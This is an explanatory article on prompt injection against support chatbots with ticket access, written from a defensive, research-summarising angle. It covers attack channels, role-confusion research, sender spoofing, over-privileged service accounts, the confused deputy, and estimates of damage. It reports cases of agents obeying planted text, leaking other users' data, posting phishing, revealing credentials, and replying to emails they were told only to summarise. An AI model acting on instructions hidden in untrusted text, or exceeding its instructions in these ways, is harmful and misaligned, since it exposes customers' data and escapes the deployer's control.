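# Prompt injection against support chatbots that can read and write tickets: attack surface and typical impacts

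## What is a support chatbot with ticket access, and why can a ticket give it orders?

A support chatbot is a language model, the kind of text-predicting software behind ChatGPT, that a company uses to handle customer requests. The simplest ones only answer from help pages. Companies now also connect the model to their tickets. A ticket is the stored record of one customer's request. It contains the messages between the customer and the company, any attachments, a status such as open or closed, and the notes that staff leave for one another. The chatbot can search these records, post a reply or issue a refund through tools, which are functions the model can call. A model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over one or more steps, is usually called an *agent*.

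Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the wishes of whoever deployed it or is using it. Support chatbots are exposed to it because outsiders write much of what a ticket contains. Anyone who can file a complaint can put text in front of the model, and the model may treat some of it as orders. Whether the text can work as orders depends on how a language model processes text, and how much harm follows depends on which tools the chatbot can use.

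### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical online shop has 50,000 customers and an archive of 200,000 tickets. Dana, a customer, writes in the chat window that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a new one.

The shop's software places Dana's message below standing instructions that the shop's developers wrote in advance, then sends all of this text to the model. The instructions include a request to be polite, the returns policy, and a description of each tool. The model processes the text and produces a tool call, which is a short structured line with the name of a function and its inputs. In this case, the call is to search the tickets for Dana's order number. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search and adds the result to the end of the text. The result might be an earlier ticket about the same order, with its messages and staff notes. The model then runs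 again on the whole text and produces more output, which might be a tool call that orders a new kettle or a reply to Dana. This loop repeats until the model produces a reply with no further tool call.

The model never touches the database. It only produces text, and other software acts on that text. Anything that can change what the model writes next can therefore change what happens to Dana's order, and what it writes depends partly on the old ticket from the archive. Researchers who test agents build their scenarios on this same sequence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 such scenarios, some in e-commerce. Each has a harmless request from a user and one place in the outside material, such as the message or review field of a tool result, where the attacker's text goes.

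The shop can put this system in a chat window, where customers talk to the model, or give it to employees as an assistant for summarising open tickets, looking up similar cases or drafting answers. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff assistant built at Nokia Bell Labs for faults in telecom equipment. For each new ticket, it searches a database of about 130,000 old ones, fetches up to 80 candidates and narrows them down. Other components go through system logs and manuals, and the engineers get a draft report on the likely cause and fix. Javaji and colleagues were studying the quality of those reports and do not describe any attack, but their figures give a sense of how much old text a single question can pull in.

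The customer chatbot takes messages from a stranger typing in the chat window, while the staff assistant takes requests from an employee whom the shop trusts and reads tickets that strangers wrote, possibly months ago. This difference largely determines who can attack whom, although the customer chatbot also pulls text from the archive, such as Dana's old ticket or perhaps another buyer's ticket about the same kettle.

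### Injection, jailbreaking and plain mistakes

Direct injection is prompt injection that the attacker types into the conversation with the model. Indirect injection is prompt injection that the attacker places in material the model reads while working for someone else. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, lists tickets among the usual carriers of indirect injection, alongside documents, web pages and logs. The same text can be both direct and indirect injection. For example, an attacker types instructions to a shop's chatbot on Monday, which is direct injection, and the software saves the conversation as a ticket. On Thursday, an employee asks the staff assistant to summarise the week's tickets. The instructions are now an indirect injection, in a session with different tools and a user who doesn't know they are there.

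The term "prompt injection" comes from the programmer Simon Willison. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) was responding to a demonstration from the day before, in which Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a passage and it obeyed a line inside the passage instead. Two months later, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two possible aims of an attacker: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with another one, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its standing instructions. They were thinking of customer-facing applications, and they found that simple handwritten inputs worked against GPT-3.

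In that early work, the attacker typed the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined what happens when someone other than the user writes it. They planted instructions in material that a model would later retrieve, and showed the effect on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. Dziemian and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro's paper and Greshake's with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection.

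Definitions of prompt injection still vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model. That definition excludes direct injection, which makes sense for a personal assistant because the user is also the person the assistant works for. At the shop, however, Dana is a user of the chatbot and an outsider to the company, so a useful definition has to cover what Dana types to the chatbot as well as the tickets Dana files. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar case, in which sellers write product pages that shoppers' agents read, and states that permission to publish the content carries no authority to direct the agent. Permission to file a ticket likewise carries no authority to direct the chatbot.

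People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post complaining about it. In Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application whose developer has combined trusted instructions with untrusted text. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* makes much the same distinction. If a customer gets a shop's chatbot to write something obscene, that is a jailbreak, and it embarrasses the shop. But training a model to refuse dangerous or offensive requests gives little reason to expect it to refuse a refund that the shop's policy forbids, because a refund isn't harmful in itself and is wrong here only under the shop's own rules.

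A chatbot can also make mistakes without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues noted that Bing Chat had produced unsettling messages and factual errors shortly after its launch without anyone prompting it to. The shop's chatbot could misread the returns policy and promise Dana money she is not owed. The financial loss would look the same as one from a successful injection, but the remedy is different, since better accuracy would fix the misreading but might not stop a deliberate attacker.

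*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, by Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), sorts requests into four groups: benign, out of scope (Dana asks the kettle shop for help with a tax return), abusive (somebody deliberately uses the chatbot as a free writing service) and malicious (somebody intends an attack). Sorting them automatically is hard. A classifier given only the agent's raw configuration scored 8% on the out-of-scope group, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With a structured profile of what the agent was for, it scored 76%. The researchers also stress that an instruction in a ticket is an attempt, and becomes a breach only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Many news stories about injection skip this distinction.

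### Why the model mixes up orders and information

Developers use special markers to label each part of the text as standing instructions, the user's message, or the output of a tool. Model makers then train the model to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, then tool, and the model should follow a lower source only where it does not conflict with a higher one. In the shop's case, the standing instructions are at the developer level, Dana's chat message is at the user level, and a ticket from the archive is at the tool level, the lowest.

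In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for why a model follows orders in a ticket. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the marker itself. They then gave the model text that read like a user's message but carried the marker for tool output. If markers governed how the model represents its sources, the classifier should have identified the marker as tool output nearly every time. For three of the models, it instead put the probability of "user" between 79% and 88%. Sounding like the user and carrying the user's label have much the same effect inside the model, and when the two conflict, the model tends to represent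 the text according to how it sounds.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation can't rule out every other explanation, but it fits the view in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but fall short of a hard security boundary.

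Training helps models follow higher-ranking instructions when messages conflict. OpenAI built exercises in which a low-ranking message tries to get the model to break a high-ranking one, and a short program checks which one the model followed. After practice on these, a version of the small model GPT-5 Mini went from 0.83 to 0.95 on OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between developer and user, the roles held here by the shop and Dana. It stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. It also resisted injected tool output better than before, but a score for how much people like its answers slipped from 0.46 to 0.40. Newer models may well do better than 0.95, but as long as some attacks succeed, an attacker who can file as many tickets as he likes can keep trying until one works.

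Could a better model bring the remainder to zero? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the present design can guarantee it. Their starting point is a standard result from statistics. Suppose you see one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

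error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how far apart the two sets of representations lie. At TV = 1 they never overlap and perfect sorting is possible. At 0.98 even the ideal method is wrong 1% of the time. In current models trusted and untrusted words pass through the same machinery and share a vocabulary, so the two sets overlap. The untrusted words also feed into the same computation that decides on tool calls. And since any finite amount of training covers finitely many phrasings, it can't certify the model against all the others.

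The theorem is narrower than its abstract may suggest. The overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account. They also show only one specific property to be out of reach, namely that decisions about tools stay the same when somebody re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. The proof doesn't establish how often a given model will fail. If I ran such a chatbot, I would focus on the designs that, on one obvious reading of the paper's scope section, escape the limit: separate processing for trusted and untrusted text, hard restrictions on which parts of the text can influence which, or a program outside the model that decides whether a tool call goes through.

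 The last of these is available to any shop today. A refund limit in ordinary code holds whatever the ticket contains.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, an attack that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web form pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL where a name should go and make the database run it. Parameterised queries properly fix this. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine then fills the blank without treating the text as a command, whatever the visitor writes.

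Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because of this parallel, and in 2022 he hoped the same fix would work, with separate slots for instructions and data. In an April 2023 update to his post, he says this is extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the fullest case against the parallel with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C points out that a database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Detection, training and labelling are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority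 on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programmers can repair the classic confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and suggests that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have picked the wrong job for it.

David C says there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. In the same month, OpenAI called it unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025), despite having commercial reasons to sound more hopeful. Future models might still separate instructions from data, and the 2026 survey of vulnerabilities lists typed regions of text and non-executable data blocks among the designs worth pursuing. Even that would leave much of the problem unsolved for a support desk.

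### Tickets exist to carry requests

A support chatbot needs to act on what a customer writes, whereas a database never needs to treat a customer's surname as a command. Dana's ticket asks for a new kettle, and a chatbot that ignored all requests in tickets would be safe from them but couldn't help Dana. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that there is little reason to retrieve material unless it influences the answer. OpenAI's researchers had run into this problem by 2024. Willison reports in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that their paper on ranking instructions warned that refusing every instruction in untrusted text may give people a worse service, because some of those instructions are harmless.

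The shop's rule has to be something like "act on the requests that this customer is entitled to make". To apply it, the chatbot must find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow, two steps that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) spells out. The paper adds that false data can do damage even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for example by becoming an input to a tool. A wrong order number in a ticket could do this.

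Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that earlier benchmarks for agents lacked helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that discards everything resembling an instruction can look excellent on such a test, because the test doesn't penalise it for discarding useful ones. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions in its 60 tasks, some of which involve shopping, alongside 560 injection cases.

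*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends this point with the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of the department has approved it. The problem is the claim of approval, which may be true. An agent that ignores such claims will turn down people who really have approval, but believing them means paying anyone who lies.

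To test existing defences, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause, which either claims that somebody has authorised the assistant to act or makes a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then told an email assistant only to summarise the emails, so it should never have sent a reply. An older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, replied to 54% of the emails with the claim and 50% of those without it. A version specially trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85%. The false claim made little difference in either model, so the experiment mostly shows a failure to keep to the user's instructions, which is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests but still a concern for a shop.

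They argue informally, from cases like the refund, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument depends on the agent having no way to check the claim when it must decide, which is only sometimes true. A shop keeps records, so if a ticket mentions an approval, software can look for that approval in records that customers cannot write to. The argument does apply where no such record exists, as when a customer says a kettle arrived cracked, and human staff have always had the same problem.

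Whether an instruction counts as an injection depends on the task. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that checks text against written rules, exempts instructions that the task needs and content from a source the user named. If a user asks an assistant to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email do not count as injection. This is reasonable when Alice is a colleague. But if an employee at the shop asks the assistant to deal with Dana's ticket, the same rule would exempt whatever Dana wrote.

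OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker hears from strangers all day and will sometimes believe a false story, so the employer caps what any one worker can give away. The comparison works well for lies, but it misses that a model can also mistake a customer's message for an instruction from the company, which a human worker would rarely do. Ye and colleagues measured a similar confusion in models.

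## Through which channels does an outsider's text reach the chatbot?

Dana writes to the shop's chatbot in the chat window, but an outsider can also reach the model through other channels. A support desk has many entry points because it invites strangers to write and files what they send.

The obvious channels are chat, email and web forms. In December 2025 the security testers Pen Test Partners published flaws in the rail operator Eurostar's chatbot, including prompt injection and chat identifiers that the system did not verify, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Attackers also used live chat to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, as Madgula reports in *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (2026). In a demonstration covered by SC Media, a researcher attacked a support agent built with Microsoft's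 Copilot Studio using only ordinary email. Researchers reached Salesforce's assistant through a website registration form, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. A demonstration in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* started with a ticket in Atlassian's service desk software.

An email often includes attachments and quoted earlier messages as well as the new message. A post by Simonchik (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm TrendAI that placed the injected text in an identity document. Whoever sends the latest email can also edit everything quoted below it, including words attributed to the shop. Microsoft (2026) describes invoice fraud in which criminals forged the earlier part of a thread to deceive human staff. No AI read those emails, but an assistant that summarises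 threads would face the same problem. The shop has its own copy of every message it sent, so it needn't rely on the quoted version.

### Reviews, payments and other borrowed text

Chatbots that search a company's website can pick up customers' writing along with the company's own. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues studied 17 ready-made chatbot plugins used mainly by small businesses. Fifteen could collect text from a site automatically, and they took in customer reviews as readily as product descriptions.

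To see whether this happens on real sites, without planting any text, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. That is 13% of the sample and over a third of the shops with reviews. It is probably an undercount, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers. The test measured exposure, not attacks, and left out larger platforms such as Zendesk, which the researchers consider less prone to these faults.

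Outsiders' text can also reach the chatbot through other systems. A shop's chatbot, for example, may read delivery notes from a courier or payment details from a bank. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that a stranger could send two cents to a customer of the online bank Bunq, and that the bank's assistant would read the stranger's payment description when the customer later asked about recent transactions. The assistant could then show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The researchers' company, Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents, found the flaw while testing the assistant. In network operations, the subject of *NetInjectBench*, a log line may come from a computer that an attacker already controls.

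For a shop like Dana's, the list of entry points might look like this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Is the writer identified? | Who or what reads it later | Public case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat | Any visitor | Only if the shop requires a login or another check | The customer chatbot at once; the staff assistant after the chat becomes a ticket | Eurostar; Meta |
| Email turned into tickets | Anyone with the support address | By a sender address that may be forged | Customer chatbot, staff, staff assistant | Microsoft Copilot Studio |
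| Web forms | Any visitor, unless the form requires a login | By whatever name and address the visitor types, unless the shop verifies them | Customer chatbot, staff assistant, sales tools | Salesforce; Atlassian |
| Attachments | Anyone who can file a ticket | No better than the ticket's sender, who may not have written the file | Any agent that opens the file | TrendAI's identity document |
| Quoted threads | Whoever sends the latest email | The names on older messages prove nothing | Any agent or employee who reads the whole thread | Invoice fraud against human staff |
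| Profile fields that customers can edit | The account holder, or someone who has taken over the account | By login | Any agent that looks up the customer | None well documented |
| CRM records (the customer and sales database) | Staff, import software, and outsiders through forms | Staff by login, outsiders often not at all | Sales and support assistants | Salesforce |
| Help pages, reviews and forum posts | Staff write the help pages, customers the rest | Customers often only by a screen name | The customer chatbot, for any later visitor | 13 of 100 sampled shops (exposure only) |
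| Records copied from other systems | People and programs in the other system | Depends on that system, and the copy may leave the name out | Any agent that reads the copy | Bunq |

Text can also be copied from tickets into other tools. The Decoder reports a demonstration in which a ticket reached Cursor, a tool programmers use to write code.

### The label that text gets on the way in

The channel also affects the priority assigned to the text. OpenAI's ordering of sources places text fetched by a tool at the lowest level. Kaya and colleagues found that only one of the 15 plugins that collected website text put it there. Seven gave it the system label, the highest level, so a stranger's product review would outrank messages from the shop's own customers. The remaining seven presented it as the user's words or as the chatbot's own.

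Eight live chat plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, so a visitor could change what the chatbot or the shop had supposedly said. The maker of the most widely used plugin fixed this after the researchers reported it, but many others remained vulnerable.

Role labels alone don't determine which instructions a model follows, as Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion showed, but wrong labels made attacks considerably more likely to succeed in controlled tests. Injected text triggered unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of cases where the plugin had broken the boundaries between roles, compared with 0–25% where the boundaries were intact.

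In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, through seven channels, including email, documents and three shared chat groups. Every attack from an unverified member of a chat group succeeded, with all five models. Against the most resistant model, attacks succeeded in 10.7% of the 169 cases, or about 18. Fifteen of those were the chat-group cases, which leaves about three for the other channels. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers used a different kind of attack in the chat groups. Still, a company that shares a Slack channel with its business customers should probably count it as a separate entry point.

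### Text that waits in the records

Once the shop stores a message, the agent may retrieve it in any later session. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't have to be in contact with the agent when that happens.

Suppose Dana files the kettle ticket in March. In June, a supervisor asks the staff assistant why so many lids arrive cracked, and the assistant's search returns Dana's ticket along with dozens of others. The supervisor didn't choose the ticket and may never open it. Dana can see only her own orders, but the assistant is now reading her words while working for a supervisor who can see everyone's. If the ticket contains an injection, whoever wrote it has reached a session with far more rights than a customer has.

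The later reader can be another customer, as at Bunq. The same can happen with a shop's reviews, since the chatbot may use one buyer's review to answer another buyer's question.

The source of stored text can also become unclear. If the staff assistant summarises Dana's complaint and saves the summary as an internal note, the note appears under the shop's name although most of its content is Dana's. An agent that trusts internal notes more than customers' messages would then give Dana's content that extra trust.

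The injected text can be hard to find afterwards. Kaya and colleagues checked 15 plugins for this, and 13 showed the site's owner only the visitor's question and the chatbot's answer, not which stored text the chatbot had used. An owner who noticed a strange answer would have to guess which review to delete.

### Weak sender identity

A chatbot that opens orders on request has to identify who is asking. But an email sender can put someone else's address in the "From" line, which is called spoofing.

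Zendesk's widely used ticket software had a serious flaw of this kind in 2024 that did not involve AI. Fisher (2024), in *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info*, reports that a 15-year-old researcher named Daniel read other people's support tickets, then showed that the same flaw gave access to private Slack workspaces of companies that used Zendesk. NIST's *CVE-2024-49193 Detail* (2024), the US government's public record of the flaw, lists it as an authentication bypass by spoofing that affected Zendesk before 2 July 2024.

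Zendesk at first rejected Daniel's report because its reward programme excluded problems with email authentication. Daniel took the findings to some of the companies that used the software and received more than $50,000 from them. In July 2024 Zendesk confirmed that it had fixed the problem with filters that block certain types of automated email. After Daniel went public, Zendesk said that it had no evidence of malicious use and that Daniel had forfeited the reward by contacting third parties before the fix. Zendesk did not mention in that statement that it had already rejected the report, which makes its explanation less convincing.

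The ticket system accepted an outsider as someone entitled to read the ticket before a chatbot could have been involved, and a chatbot that relied on the system's check would have done the same. A similar failure has since occurred with chatbots. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti, in which some customer-service chatbots mistook a forged sender for the real customer. One result was effectively a phishing email from a company's own support address. De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in such chatbots.

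The email standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC help the receiving system judge whether a message really comes from the domain it appears to come from. According to Zendesk's guide, these checks are always on for mail from a company's own support staff, but the company chooses how strict to be with customers' mail. Customer messages that fail the checks go into a queue of suspended tickets. Zendesk explains that if the company leaves the checks off, a spoofed email may become an ordinary ticket.

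A company might leave sender authentication checks off because they can send legitimate customers' messages to the suspended queue. Many companies publish a support address at their own domain and forward the mail to Zendesk, and Zendesk (2025) acknowledges that forwarding often loses the original sender's authentication. A Zendesk help article describes a warning icon that staff can click when a message with a doubtful sender gets through. A chatbot receives the same warning only if the software passes it to the model. Even a perfect check of the domain wouldn't reveal that someone had broken into a customer's mailbox.

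Web forms can be weaker still, because a company may accept any address that a visitor types. In October 2025, somebody used this to send the security journalist Brian Krebs thousands of ticket notices from the support desks of Discord, NordVPN, The Washington Post and others. Zendesk told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it recommends accepting tickets only from verified users, but that some companies prefer to allow anonymous ones for business reasons. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* covers a similar wave in January 2026. Zendesk wrote in its advisory on such spam that it was a possible side effect of a setting that many of its customers use, and "not a Zendesk vulnerability".

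In March 2026, Zendesk began by default to suspend tickets from visitors who hadn't signed in until they clicked a link sent to the address they had given (Zendesk, 2026). Companies can switch this off, and some asked for that option before the rollout started. On Zendesk's user forum, Tommy12 (2026) objected in *Verification for anonymous help center requests* to burdening customers with an additional email, and another user had a form that staff fill in for customers. The check doesn't cover requests that arrive by email, messaging or phone.

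Email verification was meant to stop spam and does little to prevent prompt injection. Clicking the verification link shows that a person controls a mailbox, which anyone can get for free. The ticket then enters the queue with its text and attachments unchanged.

### Listing the entry points of a particular chatbot

A good way for a deployer to start is to take one real request, print everything the model received while handling it, and ask of each passage who could have written it. Doing this for Dana's kettle would turn up the old ticket, and perhaps a courier's note that nobody at the shop had thought of as outside text. The same exercise for the staff assistant will give a different list. Some further questions help with what a single request won't show:

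- Which forms, mailboxes, imports and website pages can add text to the records the chatbot searches, and which of them accept text from people who haven't signed in?
- For each field that a tool returns, can a customer or another company change it?
- What did the system check before it put a customer's name on a message, and does that check survive forwarding?
- Which other agents read the same records, on whose behalf, and for how long do old records stay searchable?
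- Does text written by a model go back into the records, and can a later reader tell which outsider's words it came from?
- What label does each kind of text carry when it reaches the model?
- If the chatbot does something odd next month, will the logs show which records it had read?

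## What can the chatbot's tools reach, and on whose authority?

Anyone who could have written text the model received might steer the chatbot. What they could gain depends on the chatbot's reach, which means all the data its tools can read and all the actions they can take. Two shops can run the same model, equally prone to following instructions in tickets, and face very different losses, because each shop chooses its own tools and whose login they use.

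### Reading, writing, sending and delegating

David C estimates the damage from a successful injection by supposing that the attacker had direct access to the chatbot's tools and considering the worst thing they could do. To do this, the shop needs a list of those tools and some way of sorting them.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, into three groups. Perception tools observe something, such as a database or web search results. Reasoning tools help with planning or arithmetic, and action tools change something outside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the sorting, and 14 people who each labelled 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers, most of which included at least one action tool.

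Reasoning tools, such as calculators, matter little at a support desk because they don't expose anyone's data. Action tools carry such different risks that it helps to split them into tools for writing, sending and delegating.

A read tool can search tickets, open an order or look up a customer. At worst, misusing it brings other people's data into the model's context. An attacker still has to extract that data, which is why Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" includes a way to send data out, alongside private data and untrusted text in the same agent. A customer chatbot can send data out simply by replying.

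With a writing tool, the model can change the shop's records, for example by closing a ticket, correcting a delivery address or issuing a refund. If the tool is misused, the shop may lose money it can't get back, or staff may no longer be able to trust the records. Sending tools deliver text to people, for instance by email, so misuse can send private data to a stranger or send a fraudster's message under the shop's name.

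Delegation is the hardest capability to judge. If the chatbot can hand a task to another agent, the worst result depends on what that agent can do, which the chatbot's own list of tools doesn't show.

Some tools belong to more than one kind. In many ticketing systems, a public reply changes the ticket and emails the customer. Even a plain edit counts as sending if an outsider can see the edited field.

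The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) uses the term "authority amplification" for the way tools let a misled model take incorrect actions, not just produce incorrect text. The survey adds that the risk grows when an agent's permissions are broader than its task needs or stay valid for a long time. Such permissions go against least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights its job requires.

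### Whose login the tools use

When the shop's software searches the tickets for an order number, the database checks the request against an account's rights. If the account is Dana's, the search returns only Dana's tickets, regardless of the model's query. If it belongs to the employee using the staff assistant, the search returns only what that employee is allowed to see, and a supervisor can see more than a new recruit. The shop can also give the software its own login, called a service account, which has the same rights no matter who is chatting.

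Business software often lets the customer choose whose permissions an agent uses. ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for internal support tickets, describes two options in *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025). By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever started it. It can instead run as an "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles. ServiceNow explains that a task can then succeed even if the person who started it has lower privileges. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, similarly has a "delegate" mode, in which the agent acts for a user, and an "ambient" mode, in which it acts as itself.

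The shop has decent reasons to use a service account. Overnight sorting of new tickets runs without a signed-in user. Dana has no right to create orders in the shop's warehouse system, but the chatbot must create one to send a new kettle. The account becomes a problem when the shop gives it every right that any task might need and then uses it for every task.

Running the assistant with the employee's rights can also give it too much access, because those rights cover a whole job and the assistant may need only a small part of them. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026), an agent without role masking inherits all the roles of the user who triggered it. With role masking, the agent gets only the user's roles that are also on an approved list. Role masking doesn't apply to agents that run as an AI user, so the company has to assign the right roles to that fixed identity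 from the start.

ServiceNow's documentation also warns that when an administrator lists which roles may start a given agent, the list has no effect on what the agent can read or change once it is running.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in a certain directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The same directory held the company's billing file. When a customer named that file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write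 because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The fundamental problem, he writes, is that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

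A ticket search can fail in the same way. Suppose Dana mistypes the order number for the kettle and enters somebody else's. If the chatbot runs on a service account that may read every ticket, the database checks the shop's permissions rather than Dana's and returns the stranger's ticket with name, address and complaint. This can happen without any injection, and an attacker who does inject text can choose which tickets to request.

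*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let R be the set of all permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target such that

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks to see all salaries, and the agent, which has that access for administrative work, fetches them. It follows from the definition that an agent running with exactly the user's rights can never be a confused deputy in this sense, because the two conditions would contradict each other. That is a strong argument for letting the chatbot search with Dana's login.

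However, the definition leaves out an important case because it compares the agent only with the person who started the task, not with the person who wrote the text. When the supervisor searches for cracked lids, the supervisor and the assistant may both read every ticket, so the conditions are not met, even if an instruction in Dana's ticket determines what the assistant does next.

David C quotes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule covers the supervisor's case. Taken literally, it would also stop the assistant from comparing different customers' complaints, since no customer may read another customer's ticket.

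Tymshare's fix was a command that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and couldn't give it one for the billing file because he never had one. At the shop, the chat software would pass the search tool a capability for Dana's tickets, and an order number alone wouldn't give access to any tickets.

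*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways agents make the confused deputy problem harder. An agent's decisions depend on the prompt and partly on chance, while Hardy's compiler would do the same thing every time. The agent's authority comes from a chain of people, companies, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's customer had to supply the file name openly.

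*Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster by Rodney Beede of Life360 at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports a month-long test of two working agents that employees reached through the messaging service Slack. One helped with IT and security questions, and the other helped programmers. The agents acted through service accounts with excessive rights instead of using the permissions of the person asking. In threads with several participants, an agent mixed up the people involved and leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to GitHub, a code storage service, continued after an explicit disconnection. Beede also got an agent to reveal part of a service account's credentials and to post a phishing message in a channel for all staff.

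Neither agent handled customers' tickets, and this was a deliberate test, so it doesn't show how common such faults are at support desks. The mixed-up threads are still a warning for support desks, since a ticket can easily have several participants, such as the customer, a courier and two employees.

### The same mistake in four settings

Suppose the shop tries four versions of its chatbot, all using the same model. In each, an outsider's text gets the model to do the worst its tools allow.

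| Setting | What the tools can reach | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Help pages only | A wrong answer |
| B | The tickets of the signed-in customer | About 4 records exposed |
| C | All tickets, through a service account | 200,000 records exposed |
| D | As in C, plus refunds of up to £100 each, at most 20 a day | 200,000 records exposed and £2,000 lost per day |

In every row, the model mistakes an outsider's words for an instruction from the shop, and only the consequences differ. The figure for setting B is the average number of tickets per customer, 200,000 divided by 50,000. Moving from B to C exposes 50,000 times as many records, and the shop might make that move by changing the login in one configuration file.

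A better model can't easily make up for this. Suppose that 1% of injection attempts succeed, and that each success exposes every record within reach. The average loss per attempt is then

success rate × records within reach,

which gives 0.04 records in setting B and 2,000 in setting C. To bring setting C down to the average loss of setting B through the model alone, the shop would have to cut the success rate by a factor of 50,000, to one in five million.

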